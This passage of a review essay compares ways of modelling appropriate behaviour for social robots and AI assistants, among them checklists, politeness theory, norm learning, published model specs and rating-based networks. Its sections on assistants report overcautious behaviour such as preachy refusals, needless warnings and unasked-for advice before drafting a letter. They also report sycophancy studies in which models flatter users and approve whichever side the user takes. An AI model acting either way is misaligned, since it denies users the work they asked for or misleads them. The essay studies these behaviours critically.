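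The factors named for this case are the situation, because space in front differs from space at the side; individual specifics, because people varied; and customary practice, because every society has its usual distances. The anthropologist Edward Hall, who first described such distances, linked them to relationships: up to 0.45 metres for lovers, family and close friends, and 0.45 to 1.2 metres for conversations with other friends. More than 70 per cent of participants stopped the robot in the second zone, and the researchers concluded that people were treating it rather like a colleague. If so, the same measurement is also evidence about relations. People also let the robot come closer on some of the repeated trials (0.73 metres instead of 0.82, in one comparison), as if they were getting used to it, an effect that could obviously have been listed under familiarity.

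When people greet each other, they start to bow or nod a fraction of a second before they speak. In the last experiment, reported in *Time Lag Effects of Utterance to Communicative Actions on CG Character-Human Greeting* (2006), Yamamoto and Watanabe varied this lag in an animated character. A lag of about 0.3 seconds suited a familiar greeting, and a longer one suited a polite greeting. They had already found the same 0.3-second lag with a physical robot in *Time lag effects of utterance to communicative actions on robot-human greeting interaction* (2003).

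Measurements of real greetings fit the first half of this result. *Analysis of the delay of utterance to communicative actions*, by Yamamoto, Ikeya and Watanabe, reports filming ten male students in pairs. Speech followed movement by about 0.3 seconds on average, regardless of the kind of greeting. All ten students already knew each other, so the recordings cannot show whether people wait longer with strangers. The evidence for a longer pause in polite greetings comes from people's impressions of the artificial greetings.

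Here Bellon and colleagues name familiarity, the habits of a group, and place (Japan). Familiarity is well chosen. The study offers no comparison for the other two because it took place in one country. Bellon and colleagues suggest that the preferred delays would probably be different in other cultures, or might not matter at all. It is hard to think of a result from Germany or Brazil that would contradict this.

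### A reminder in the retirement home

In their thought experiment, Bellon and colleagues plan a robot rather than explain results. The robot works in a retirement home in a German-speaking country and has to remind the residents, as a group, of a leisure activity. Bellon and colleagues go through every criterion and ask whether it matters and what the robot should do about it.

They begin with the situation. Because of the place, the robot should keep a larger distance than it might in some other societies, and should use *Sie*, the formal German word for "you", with people it doesn't know well. It should also expect listeners with physical or cognitive limitations. Since a retirement home is fairly private, the robot needn't speak as it would on a public occasion. The framing favours informality because the reminder is a regular and not very serious event, so the robot may joke and use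 colloquial language, and needn't explain at length. It should time the reminder so that people can finish what they are doing and get to the room, and so that it doesn't wake anyone.

The individuals are old, and their generation may expect a formal address where younger people would accept *du*, the informal "you". Residents who are hard of hearing need a louder, clearer voice, though others may find it discriminatory. Those who walk slowly need more notice. Personal tastes matter less in an announcement to a group, but if one resident needs encouragement, the robot could address everybody first and then speak to that person in a way that suits them.

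Under the type-of-action factor, the robot may interrupt conversations, because it can't wait until nobody is talking. A short interjection before the announcement would work like tapping a glass before a speech. Bellon and colleagues add that the robot needs no particular tact, because the subject isn't sensitive. It may try to persuade people to come as well as remind them. At worst, they will ignore it, so a small blunder is acceptable.

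The robot and the residents already know each other, so they don't need introductions. But the robot provides a service, not companionship, so its tone should stay fairly neutral, and it must be clear that the activity is voluntary. Finally, custom requires friendliness, politeness and respect for the law on care. If activities in this home always start ten minutes late, the robot may allow for that. Designers should consult specialists in the ethics of care about the ethical norms that protect vulnerable people.

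This is a good list of things to think about. An engineer working alone might well forget the slow walkers, the habit of starting late, or the possibility that a loud voice could insult someone. An experienced carer probably wouldn't forget any of them, but the exercise doesn't compare its list with what a carer would come up with.

The five factors conflict over whether the robot should address residents as *Sie* or *du*. The residents' age and the neutral tone of a service provider favour *Sie*, while the relaxed framing favours *du*. The rule about place prescribes *Sie* for people whom the robot hardly knows, but these residents see it every day. Some of this conflict could be resolved by having the robot say *Sie* in a light manner, since Germans often joke with people they call *Sie*. However, that solution comes from knowing how Germans talk, because the five factors do not rank age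 above framing. In a home where everyone has used *du* for years, the robot would need to use *du* as well.

The case studies could have helped with another recommendation, that the robot address the whole room and then turn, in front of the others, to the one resident who needs persuading. In the barista experiment, people rated remarks to both guests as the most polite and thought less of remarks that singled one of them out. That is a reason to hesitate over the recommendation, though the finding may not carry over, because an invitation is kinder than most of the barista's remarks. The exercise has no step in which the designer checks the recommendation against the case studies.

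The assumption that a sing-along is never a sensitive subject is also doubtful. For a resident who used to go with her husband and buried him last week, a sing-along is about as sensitive as dessert is for the couple in the restaurant.

Bellon and colleagues set aside roles and power almost entirely. They reason that roles matter where people meet as superior and employee or teacher and pupil, but the people in this scene are probably all just residents. They expect no imbalance of power, because the robot only makes a suggestion and has no authority to enforce it.

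This covers only the robot and the residents. A retirement home also has carers, managers and visiting relatives, and residents may depend on the staff for meals, washing and medicine. If the staff send a robot to invite a resident to an event, she may think they want her to go. She may then attend to avoid seeming difficult, even if the robot says that attendance is voluntary. Residents also bring other identities with them, such as former teacher, spouse or regular Thursday pianist. An announcement that ignores the pianist's role could cause more offence than one that uses the wrong pronoun.

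Other parts of the exercise already assume something of the kind. There would be little need to stress that the activity is voluntary if nobody could feel obliged, and ethical norms are especially important here because the residents may be vulnerable. Persuasion makes the omission more serious. In the experiment with the tap on the hand, a very simple gesture made people more compliant. Bellon and colleagues may still be right that robots cannot yet persuade people as subtly as people can, through rhetoric or by mirroring gestures.

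None of this proves that residents would feel pressured. To find out, somebody would have to ask them, preferably without staff in the room, or see whether more of them decline when no carer is standing next to the robot. Even without that evidence, the checklist does contain questions about power and roles, and its developers answered them too quickly. They do say that theirs is only one, possibly incomplete, way of going through the list, and that care workers must judge particular limitations case by case. A designer who involved care workers from the start might get different answers to half the questions.

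### Explaining after the fact

The explanations of the five experiments look more systematic side by side than one at a time. The crosses mark the factors that Bellon and colleagues name.

| Case | Type of action | Situation | Individuals | Relations | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barista's remarks | × | × | × | × | × |
| Child or adult | × | × | | | |
| Touch | | | × | × | × |
| Hallway | | × | × | | × |
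| Greeting | | × | | × | × |

Sixteen of the 25 cells have crosses, and it would be easy to add more. Driving towards someone and driving past them are two types of action, as are a familiar greeting and a polite one, or a practical touch and an affectionate one. The distances in the hallway can be read as signs of a relationship, and parenthood can go under individuals or relations. These assignments, which the model allows but does not require, would fill six of the nine empty cells with material from the studies themselves.

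As with the waiter's quiet word, the five-factor model could also have explained the opposite results. If parents had wanted the robot to speak to them and leave their children alone, role identities would have explained it, because parents decide who talks to their children. If friends had preferred the longer pause before a greeting, a possible explanation would have been that friends are in less of a hurry.

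These reversals are imaginary, but something close to them happened in two of the cases. Bellon and colleagues took the influence of mood on the barista's appropriateness, and of a mechanical appearance on touch, as signs that individual specifics matter. But the barista study found that the meeting's mood had no effect on appropriateness, and Hoffmann's survey found that a mechanical rather than humanlike look had no effect either. An explanation that fits a finding and its absence equally well does not support the model.

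The choice of cases weakens them further as evidence. The developers found these studies in the literature search they used to build the model, so it is unsurprising that the model fits them. They may also have passed over studies that fitted less well. The experiments also measured different things. The barista's audience rated appropriateness itself, but the people in the hallway reported their own discomfort, Hoffmann's scale ran from unpleasant or unacceptable to pleasant or acceptable, and the parents said what they liked. Someone may feel uncomfortable when a robot passes half a metre away and still think its behaviour appropriate.

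Five experiments on speech, touch, distance and timing, by teams who didn't have the model in mind, produced no result that plainly called for a sixth factor. This is only modest evidence that the five factors are sufficient, because they are so broad, and other findings may be harder to fit. *Humans and robots need to learn to understand each other*, from Eindhoven University of Technology, reports that predictability was crucial in experiments on how robots should pass people, and that a robot became less predictable when it began to move out of sight. The model doesn't list predictability among its criteria. It could fit under consequences or the arrangement of the space, but a designer using the model as a checklist needs to see it named.

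The shared vocabulary is worth more. Engineers who study corridors and psychologists who study greetings seldom read each other's work, and the factors let them see that both have found something about familiarity. The vocabulary also helps researchers find gaps. For example, the barista study varied the kind of meeting and the tone but never how well the robot knew its guests, which the next experiment could test.

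### A test the model could fail

A first test of the model would need no new participants. Two analysts who know the model could read the same twenty papers on robots and independently mark the three most important factors in each. If they chose at random, they would agree on 1.8 of the three on average (3 × 3 ÷ 5), so they would have to do clearly better than that. If they didn't, the factors would be too vague even to sort results that are already known.

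Prediction is more demanding, and researchers in this field already fix their designs before collecting data. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues, in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, preregistered an experiment on whether the size of the room and the load on people's working memory change how close they let a robot come. In the model's terms, the first belongs to the situation and the second to the individual. A test of the model itself could go like this:

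1. Researchers write a hundred new scenes with a robot, varying all five factors. In one, the barista tells a nervous applicant that she looks confident. In another it says the same thing after serving her every morning for a year.
2. Sixty forecasters, whom the researchers divide at random into two groups, predict how appropriate people will find the robot in each scene, on a scale from 0 to 9. One group has the five factors and their criteria. The other has the same amount of time and no list.
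3. The researchers lodge the predictions in a public registry, along with the analysis they intend to carry out.
4. Only then do other people rate the scenes.

The number of raters limits how accurate a forecast can appear. Each barista video received four ratings on each scale. If individual ratings scatter by about one point, an average of four will typically be off by half a point, so even a perfect forecast would look mediocre. With a hundred raters for each scene, the error falls to a tenth of a point.

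Two further comparisons would make the test more rigorous. One is with a forecast that adds the average effect of the behaviour to the average effect of the situation, as in the older grids. If five factors don't predict better than these two, the other three aren't justified. The other comparison is with a language model's forecast, since language models did so well on the grid ratings. The list of factors could still be useful if the language model predicted better, because a designer can read the list and dispute it. But it could hardly count as an account of how people judge if forecasters without the list predicted better than those using it.

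## The view that appropriateness can be written as rules

Suppose a restaurant owner tells her robot waiter never to interrupt a quarrel. If a quarrelling couple would have welcomed an interruption, the rule was wrong, and she knows which words to change. The five-factor model cannot be proved wrong in this way. People who want to write appropriateness as rules think the risk of being proved wrong is worth taking, because guests can read a written rule and dispute it before the robot acts on it, an inspector can check whether the robot followed it, and the owner can enforce it by having the programmers correct any breach.

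OpenAI defends the Model Spec, its published rules for how its language models should behave, on similar grounds. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company argues that people need a written target to tell whether an odd reply is a fault or a deliberate choice. It adds that its staff could often agree once they had written down a trade-off precisely enough to see what they disagreed about. OpenAI also disputes the suggestion that a clever enough model could work out good behaviour from an instruction like "be helpful and safe". It argues that intelligence alone doesn't settle how to trade one value against another, and that such a short instruction would leave every decision to the model and give people nothing to debate.

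This argument holds however capable models become, but some of OpenAI's reasons for having rules do not. The company acknowledges that some rules only make up for a model's lack of intelligence. It used to tell models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learned to do this without being told. Some rules about manners might become unnecessary in the same way, although people would still want to know what the model was aiming for.

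### Face and the weight of a request

The best-known attempt to find the rules behind politeness comes from the linguists Brown and Levinson. In *Politeness* (1987), they divide face, or public self-image, into two wants. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be left free to do as one pleases. Criticism threatens positive face, while a request threatens negative face because it puts pressure on the hearer to do something. A speaker who wants something can ask bluntly, soften the request with friendliness, soften it with deference and apology, merely hint, or keep quiet. According to Brown and Levinson, speakers move further along this list as the weight of the request increases:

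W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition, as their culture ranks it. Brown and Levinson suggest scoring each on a short scale that starts at 1. Suppose the robot waiter wants a customer to move to another table so that a large party can sit together. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 5.

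| What the robot asks | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first-time guest to move | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| A regular guest to move | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| A cook on her break to move | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| A first-time guest to pass an empty plate | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The robot could simply ask the cook to take table six. It should be more careful with the regular, and should give the first-time guest an apology and a reason. The formula determines this order but not the wording, because it sets no threshold for when a friendly request should become an apologetic one. Researchers could still test the order by asking people which wording suits which hearer.

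The last row of the table shows a weakness in the formula. Asking a stranger for a plate gets the same weight as asking a regular to change tables, so both should need equally careful wording. In practice, "May I?" is enough for the plate, while even a regular will expect a reason for having to move. The formula also has no interaction term, so being a stranger rather than a regular adds two points to every request, however small. The interaction between behaviour and situation explained a substantial share of the ratings in the grids, so a plain sum probably misses something here too.

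The quarrelling couple are a harder case. The quarrel doesn't change their distance from the waiter or their power over it, so only R can rise. Brown and Levinson let R depend on circumstances, but then somebody has to decide how much worse an interruption is during a quarrel, which is the judgement the robot needed from the formula. Their theory deals better with emergencies, in which speakers may drop all face-saving. This explains why a shouted warning about a falling shelf offends nobody.

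In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described four things speakers expect of each other: quantity (give as much information as is needed and no more), quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). These maxims are expectations more than orders. If a guest asks how the fish is and the waiter answers that the lamb is excellent, the guest assumes the answer is relevant and infers that the lamb is probably the better choice.

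Grice knew that his four headings left out tact, and mentioned "be polite" as a further maxim of a different kind. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example of a reply that lacks tact. A user says that Massachusetts is their favourite state, and the assistant points out that, strictly speaking, it is a commonwealth. The correction is true, clear and short, but OpenAI marks it as condescending.

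### Leaving the choice with the user

The information systems researcher Brian Whitworth applied politeness to software in *Polite Computing* (2005). He defines politeness as voluntarily giving the other party control over an interaction. Under this definition, courteous phrases hardly matter. A program that changes the user's home page without permission is rude even if it displays the word "please". To be polite, it has to request permission first and accept a refusal, but the request can be plainly worded.

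Whitworth turns the definition into five rules. Clippy, the animated paperclip that came with Microsoft Office 97, is an obvious test of these rules and one of the cases to which Bellon and colleagues applied their five factors. When someone typed "Dear", Clippy appeared, said they seemed to be writing a letter and asked whether they wanted help.

| Whitworth's rule for polite software | How Clippy did |
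|---|---|
| Respect the user's choices and don't act pre-emptively | Badly: it appeared without being called and broke people's concentration |
| Act openly | Well: nobody could overlook it |
| Give information that the user can understand | Fairly well: it made its offers in plain language |
| Remember what the user chose before | Badly: people who always wrote letters unaided could get the same offer again |
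| Respond to the user instead of pursuing an agenda | Mixed: it answered questions, but also pressed its own guess about the task |

Under Whitworth's rules, Clippy's faults were in respect and memory, not secrecy or jargon. This diagnosis is more specific than a list of factors that might have mattered. But Clippy was already notorious when Whitworth wrote the rules, so they did not predict its failure, just as the explanations of the robot experiments did not predict their results.

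A comparison with later software is slightly better evidence. Office XP, in which Microsoft switched Clippy off by default, put a small button beside pasted text. The button offered a choice of formats only when the user clicked it. Whitworth's definition implies that people should mind the button less than Clippy, and it never became a well-known example of bad software. However, Clippy also had eyes and eyebrows and tapped on the screen, so the difference in choice may not explain all of the difference in irritation.

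The definition has trouble accounting for the effort of choosing. A program that asks permission before every step leaves every choice to the user but is exhausting to use. OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that people who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything out of habit, in which case the extra questions leave them with less control. People also have to pay attention to an offer before they can decline it. The couple in the restaurant can refuse dessert, but only after the waiter has intruded. Whitworth could reply that the waiter took away their choice of what to attend to, but that would make nearly every unexpected remark impolite.

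### Norms that a robot can be taught

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz have worked together on what a robot needs in order to understand and obey norms. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction, within a community, to perform or not perform an action in a given context. An instruction counts as a norm only if enough members of the community follow it and demand that others follow it too.

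Each condition excludes something. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so it is only a common preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people both do it and insist on it. The condition about compliance rules out dead letters, such as a sign requiring ties in a club where nobody has worn one for years. Malle and colleagues write the definition as

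N = ⟨S, C, A, D*f*, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context, A the action and P the share of people who comply. D*f* combines the type of instruction with its force. It can run from −1 for the strictest prohibition through 0 for something merely permitted to +1 for the strictest requirement.

Context is part of a norm because people seem to recall norms by place. Malle proposed in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that sights and sounds familiar from earlier encounters activate the right set of norms at once, often without conscious thought. He also guessed that people know more norms than words. If he is right, neither a person nor a robot could search through all their norms before each act.

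In 2020, Malle and colleagues reported two studies of how contexts activate norms. In one, 80 people saw pictures of eight places, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. They had up to 60 seconds per picture to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. On average, 77 per cent named a place's most popular requirement, but a fifth or less named the tenth most popular. The requirements were highly specific to each place. Of the 80 in the eight top-ten lists, 70 appeared on only one list, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

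In the other study, 100 people saw a picture of a place and pressed a key to indicate whether each of several actions was required there. Some participants judged whether the actions were prohibited instead. Half of the actions came from the earlier lists for that place and half from the lists for other places. People recognised the place's own requirements more than 90 per cent of the time, in about 1.1 seconds, but they also accepted about half of the requirements from other places. Those judging prohibitions were slower and less discriminating, and accepted between 70 and 82 per cent whether or not the prohibition came from the list for that place.

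These results support the idea that places bring requirements to mind, but give much weaker support for prohibitions, possibly because many prohibitions apply almost everywhere. For example, "no shouting" is a correct answer for a library and a defensible one for a restaurant. The studies also tested only part of the definition. Participants reported what people are supposed to do, but nobody checked whether people in real libraries do it, so a norm that everyone knows but hardly anyone follows would still have counted.

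Malle and colleagues want designers to collect such answers, add professional manuals and interviews, and give the result to the robot as a starting set of norms. The robot then improves this set by playing a game with people from the community where it will work. For example, it might be told that it is at the nurses' desk and has to take Ms Jones her medication. It proposes a series of actions, and a human teacher corrects it. The teacher can point out that the robot has mistaken the context, forgotten a norm (such as asking the chief physician's permission for pain medication), or given a norm the wrong force, for instance by entering a room before announcing itself.

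The game can teach a robot prohibitions that it might miss by watching. A robot in a well-run restaurant might never see a waiter interrupt a quarrel, so it couldn't tell whether interrupting is forbidden or simply hasn't come up. In the game, the robot can propose the interruption and a teacher can forbid it, without any harm. Malle and colleagues expect people to volunteer requirements more readily than prohibitions, so the robot may have to propose a forbidden act before anyone thinks of the rule against it.

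To choose an action, the robot compares what it would cost to break each norm. It pays for breaches but earns nothing for compliance, since otherwise it could collect endless credit for all the objects it isn't crashing into. Even efficiency is a norm, with a force of perhaps 0.3. Suppose that guests have taught the robot waiter that interrupting a quarrel has a force of −0.9 and offering dessert when the plates are empty has a force of +0.5. If the robot simply adds up the costs, it calculates:

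- offering dessert now breaks the prohibition and costs 0.9;
- keeping away breaks the norms on dessert and efficiency, and costs 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

The robot keeps away, as it should. But suppose the designer adds a mild norm, with a force of 0.2, that waiters should clear empty plates promptly. Keeping away would now break norms with a combined force of 1.0, so the robot approaches the table. A few trivial norms together outweigh a serious one. The designer could make the robot always follow the strongest norm, but then no number of good reasons could justify breaking it.

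To its credit, the model is specific enough for a reader to find this fault. Unlike the five-factor model, it has weights, a rule for conflicts and a definite output. It had much less evidence behind it as a working system, because in 2020 Malle and colleagues had measured people's norms but had not yet fully tested a robot that used them.

### The documents that AI companies publish

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its assistant, Claude, are the most widely applied rule-based models of appropriateness, though both also cover much more serious matters. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi described an earlier version of OpenAI's document as a chain of command with one set of rules for safety and another for performance.

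The chain of command ranks instructions by their source. Fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's adjustable instructions come next, then those of the developer who built the app, then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest, and even a hint can override them. For example, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

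Most of the advice on tone consists of guidelines. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI tells the assistant to sound like a colleague, not a close friend, and to write replies that a user could show to a coworker, teacher or doctor. A user who types "Hello" should get a courteous offer of help, while one who types "yooooooooo" should get a "Yo!" back. In Brown and Levinson's terms, the default is to treat the user as socially distant until the user acts more familiar.

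OpenAI wants the assistant to use contextual cues to work out what people mean, but forbids it to make uninvited personal remarks about what it notices. If a student asks for help with algebra while a television is on in the background, the assistant should help with the algebra and not suggest turning the television off. If a video shows someone in traditional clothing asking for dinner ideas, the assistant should not choose recipes to match the clothes. In the terms of the five-factor model, the clothing is an observable that the assistant should not treat as an indicator.

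OpenAI does not want its models to moralise unasked. Refusals should "never be preachy", and a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without a list of ethical questions. OpenAI also distinguishes between similar wordings, accepting "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" but rejecting a refusal to "engage with content like that" because it sounds judgemental.

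It is less strict about unasked-for advice. In another example, a user who is fed up with their job wants a resignation letter for the next day. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the assistant pauses before drafting it, reminds the user that they are saving for a home, and suggests alternatives. Just writing the letter counts as a violation. The difference seems to be that the tobacco company raises a moral question, while the resignation threatens a goal the user has mentioned before. Some users would welcome the reminder, but others would find it as irritating as a sermon. Under Whitworth's definition, the assistant ought to write the letter and leave the decision to the user.

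According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 to add principles for users under 18, and again in August 2026 to clarify which kinds of relationship with teenagers are appropriate and how assistants should handle false premises.

Anthropic gives similar advice with a simpler framework. Its January 2026 constitution says an overcautious assistant lectures people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, adds needless warnings, and is condescending about people's ability to make their own decisions. Claude should adapt its tone to the setting, so it can be playful in a chat and precise in a technical discussion. But it should not tell even the white lies that many people consider good manners, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. OpenAI also departs from ordinary manners here, since it wants its assistant to be polite without telling white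 lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests.

### Testing assistants against the documents

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. Researchers at OpenAI picked out 225 clauses and, with help from the company's models, wrote 596 short conversations to test them. Another OpenAI model then scored each reply five times from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec, the conversation and a note on what compliance would mean in that case. A reply counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

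| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

With 596 conversations, chance alone could move a score by nearly three percentage points either way. The gap between GPT-4o and the later models is much too large to be explained by chance, though it exists partly because OpenAI has changed the document since it trained the older models. The differences among the last three models are less certain. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations occur. There are fewer than three conversations per clause, and most of the conversations are simple.

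*SpecEval* (2025) covers 16 models from six companies, again with language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the then-current version of Anthropic's constitution 84 per cent of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent. OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgemental refusals than at following clauses on political manipulation and regulated advice. The overall scores don't show which company's models behave most appropriately, since a company can also score well by publishing a document that is easy to follow.

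Following the document is different from behaving appropriately. In one of Guo and Wolfe's conversations, a developer has set up an assistant called HaikuBot that must always answer with a single haiku. A user writing to their partner asks for three haikus to choose from. Under the chain of command, the only correct reply is one haiku, but the user may well find it obtuse. The test has no step for asking users what they think of the replies.

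Such tests help hold companies accountable. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that companies that publish these documents should also report how closely their models follow them and how they ensure this. Without such reports, readers have only the company's promise that its models follow a clause against preaching. In March 2026, about four months after publishing the edition with that clause, OpenAI announced an update that reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends in one of its models.

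### When assistants protect face too much

An assistant that never preaches can still be too accommodating. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses Brown and Levinson's idea of face to define social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image more than the situation warrants. It includes soothing people who need a plain answer, giving vague advice, accepting a doubtful assumption in the question, and approving of wrong conduct. Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, so they could not detect social sycophancy in replies to questions with no answer key, such as how to deal with a difficult sister.

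The researchers gave 11 models requests for personal advice and posts from a Reddit forum in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models protected the user's face 45 percentage points more often than human respondents did. When the researchers presented conflicts from each side in turn, the models approved of whichever side the user was on in 48 per cent of cases.

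The comparison with people probably overstates the excess. People who answer strangers on Reddit are anonymous and will never meet them, so they can be blunt with little risk to themselves. A friend speaking face to face would protect face more, and under Brown and Levinson's formula, an assistant that serves its user should show more tact than a passer-by would. The test with two sides avoids this problem, because tact may explain why a model breaks bad news gently to both parties, but not why it tells both that they were right.

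In a follow-up, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant. Participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and trusted the assistant more.

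This last result is a strong argument for written rules. If a company trained its assistant only on what users like, the assistant would probably flatter them more. *ELEPHANT* found that the collections of human preferences companies use in training reward flattery. A written rule against it lets a company discourage flattery even when users' immediate reactions favour it, and lets outsiders check whether the company has done so. But such a rule is hard to apply, because a gently worded reply contains no lie and the rule doesn't specify when gentleness becomes excessive.

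### Exceptions, conflicts and judgement

The main objection to rules is that no list is long enough to cover every situation. Malle and colleagues begin with about a dozen broad contexts, such as a patient's room, and add variants for when the patient is alone, with a doctor or with a visitor. Ten such yes-or-no details produce 1,024 variants of a single room, and twenty produce more than a million. Whoever writes the rules has to know which few of these variants matter.

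Malle answered in 2015 that robots will have narrow roles. A robot in a retirement home can learn how to behave there without knowing anything about kindergartens, which considerably reduces the number of norms it needs. But a narrow role doesn't help with an unusual day in a familiar place, such as the sing-along in the week after a resident's husband has died. The argument also hardly applies to chatbots, which people consult about all sorts of things.

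Rules also conflict. OpenAI's chain of command settles disputes between instructions of different rank, but the instructions to be warm and to be clear and direct are both guidelines, so the ranking doesn't settle conflicts between them. OpenAI also says the assistant should default to inaction if two of the highest-ranked rules conflict. Inaction is sensible when the alternative is dangerous, but in ordinary company silence can offend as much as speech, and a waiter who does nothing is still treating the guests in a particular way. Some norms are also implicit, so even people who follow them perfectly could not write them down.

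Defenders of rules accept much of this. OpenAI compares its document to a written constitution, which needs case law to settle what its drafters did not foresee, and doesn't expect explicit rules to cover everything that matters. It therefore adds examples of good and bad replies. In one example, a user is dreading Monday. The good reply offers sympathy and suggests planning something small to look forward to, and the bad ones do much the same with more jokes and exclamation marks. Most readers can notice the difference, but it would be difficult to state as a rule.

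Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise prefers to cultivate judgement, partly because it worries about what an assistant might learn from a rigid rule. An assistant that must recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this is no use to them, could learn that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. If it did, it would also behave less appropriately in situations the rule doesn't cover.

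Rules are attractive partly because compliance is easy to check, and relying on judgement gives up some of that. OpenAI wants its rules to be definite enough that one reader could write a reply that another would recognise as clearly following or breaking them. A clause like "be warm" will probably pass that test less often than a ban on explicit content. The restaurant owner can likewise forbid the robot to repeat one table's conversation at another, and check its recordings for breaches. But if she wants it to offer dessert at the right moment, she will do better to show it examples from a few hundred evenings and tell it which moments were right.

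## The view that appropriateness should be learned from people's ratings

People can often judge whether behaviour is appropriate without being able to state the rule they used. The restaurant owner can say which of last week's dessert offers came at a bad moment, and most people can tell at once from a picture of a living room whether a robot should be vacuuming there. Some researchers therefore collect thousands of these judgements and fit a statistical model to them. The fitted model has the weights and output that the five-factor model lacks.

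### Simulated living rooms

Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022), in *Mind Your Manners!*, applied this approach to household robots. They built a dataset called MANNERS-DB in four steps:

1. A program placed Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a simulated living room and scattered adults, children and pets around it at random, sometimes with music playing. The rated dataset contains 750 of these scenes.
2. The program recorded each scene as 29 numbers, including how many people were present, how far away the nearest three were, whether they faced the robot, and how many were on the sofa.
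3. A circle or an arrow in the picture marked where the robot would work. Each picture came with eight possible actions: vacuuming, mopping, carrying warm food, cold food, drinks, small objects or large objects, and either tidying up (with a circle) or starting a conversation (with an arrow).
4. About 15 English speakers, recruited online, rated every action from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate) and gave their reasons. They also had to say whether the picture contained a child or an animal, which helped to catch careless raters.

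Raters thought less of vacuuming, mopping and moving furniture the closer the robot was to people. Starting a conversation followed the opposite pattern.

The scene affected ratings of some actions more than others. Differences between scenes account for about a third of the variation in individual ratings of mopping within a circle, but only about 5 per cent for carrying drinks. Knowing the scene therefore hardly helps to predict one person's rating of carrying drinks. The low figure could mean that people disagree about carrying drinks, or that nearly everyone thinks it is fine nearly everywhere.

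### A predicted rating and its uncertainty

An ordinary neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted. A Bayesian neural network has an average and a spread for each weight, and draws a new value for each weight every time it makes a prediction. Tjomsland and colleagues run theirs 100 times for each scene and take the average answer as the predicted rating. If the scene resembles many in the training data, the 100 answers should lie close together. If it is unusual, they scatter, and this scatter measures the network's unfamiliarity with the scene (its epistemic uncertainty). The network also estimates how widely people's ratings of each action vary (the aleatoric uncertainty). The two add up:

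total variance = variance of the 100 predictions + average estimated variance of the ratings

One of the test scenes looks like a party. A group stands around the robot, one man stands alone, two people relax on the sofa, and music is playing. The robot's working circle includes almost everyone. The input is 29 numbers, including a 1 for the circle, a 0 for the arrow, a 2 for the people on the sofa, a 1 for the music, and values for the distances and angles. A layer of 800 units processes these numbers and produces a rating and an uncertainty for each action.

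Both the network and the human raters gave vacuuming, mopping and carrying large objects lower ratings than in an empty room, and rated cold food and drinks as appropriate. The human raters also thought warm food was less appropriate than cold food in such a tight group, perhaps because someone might get burnt, but the network did not predict this difference. In the preprint of the same work, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) report that the predictions for a scene of this kind were off by at most 1 point.

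On 100 held-out test scenes, the network's root-mean-square error was 0.48 points. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. A plain network did slightly better, at 0.46, so the Bayesian version is worth using only if its uncertainty estimates are useful. Those estimates were higher for some unusual scenes, such as empty rooms, which make up about a tenth of the dataset. A robot could ask before acting when its uncertainty is high.

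### When the average describes nobody

Suppose ten people rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how appropriate it is for a robot to vacuum while a guest reads on the sofa. Five give it a 1 and five give it a 5. The mean is 3, or neutral, which nobody chose. A model that predicts 3 has no error when researchers compare it with the mean, but it is 2 points away from each person's rating, which is half the length of the scale. The robot also has to either vacuum or not, and a neutral rating gives it no basis for choosing.

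Whether averaging does harm depends on why the ratings differ. If people were careless, or were all estimating the same standard, their errors would tend to cancel out and the mean would be the best summary. But if five of them want a clean floor and the other five want quiet, the mean of 3 is misleading, and asking a thousand more people would only estimate it more precisely.

A network that estimates variance can at least detect the split. For each rating *y*, Tjomsland and colleagues train theirs to minimise a penalty with this main part:

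(*y* − *ŷ*)² / 2*v* + ½ log *v*

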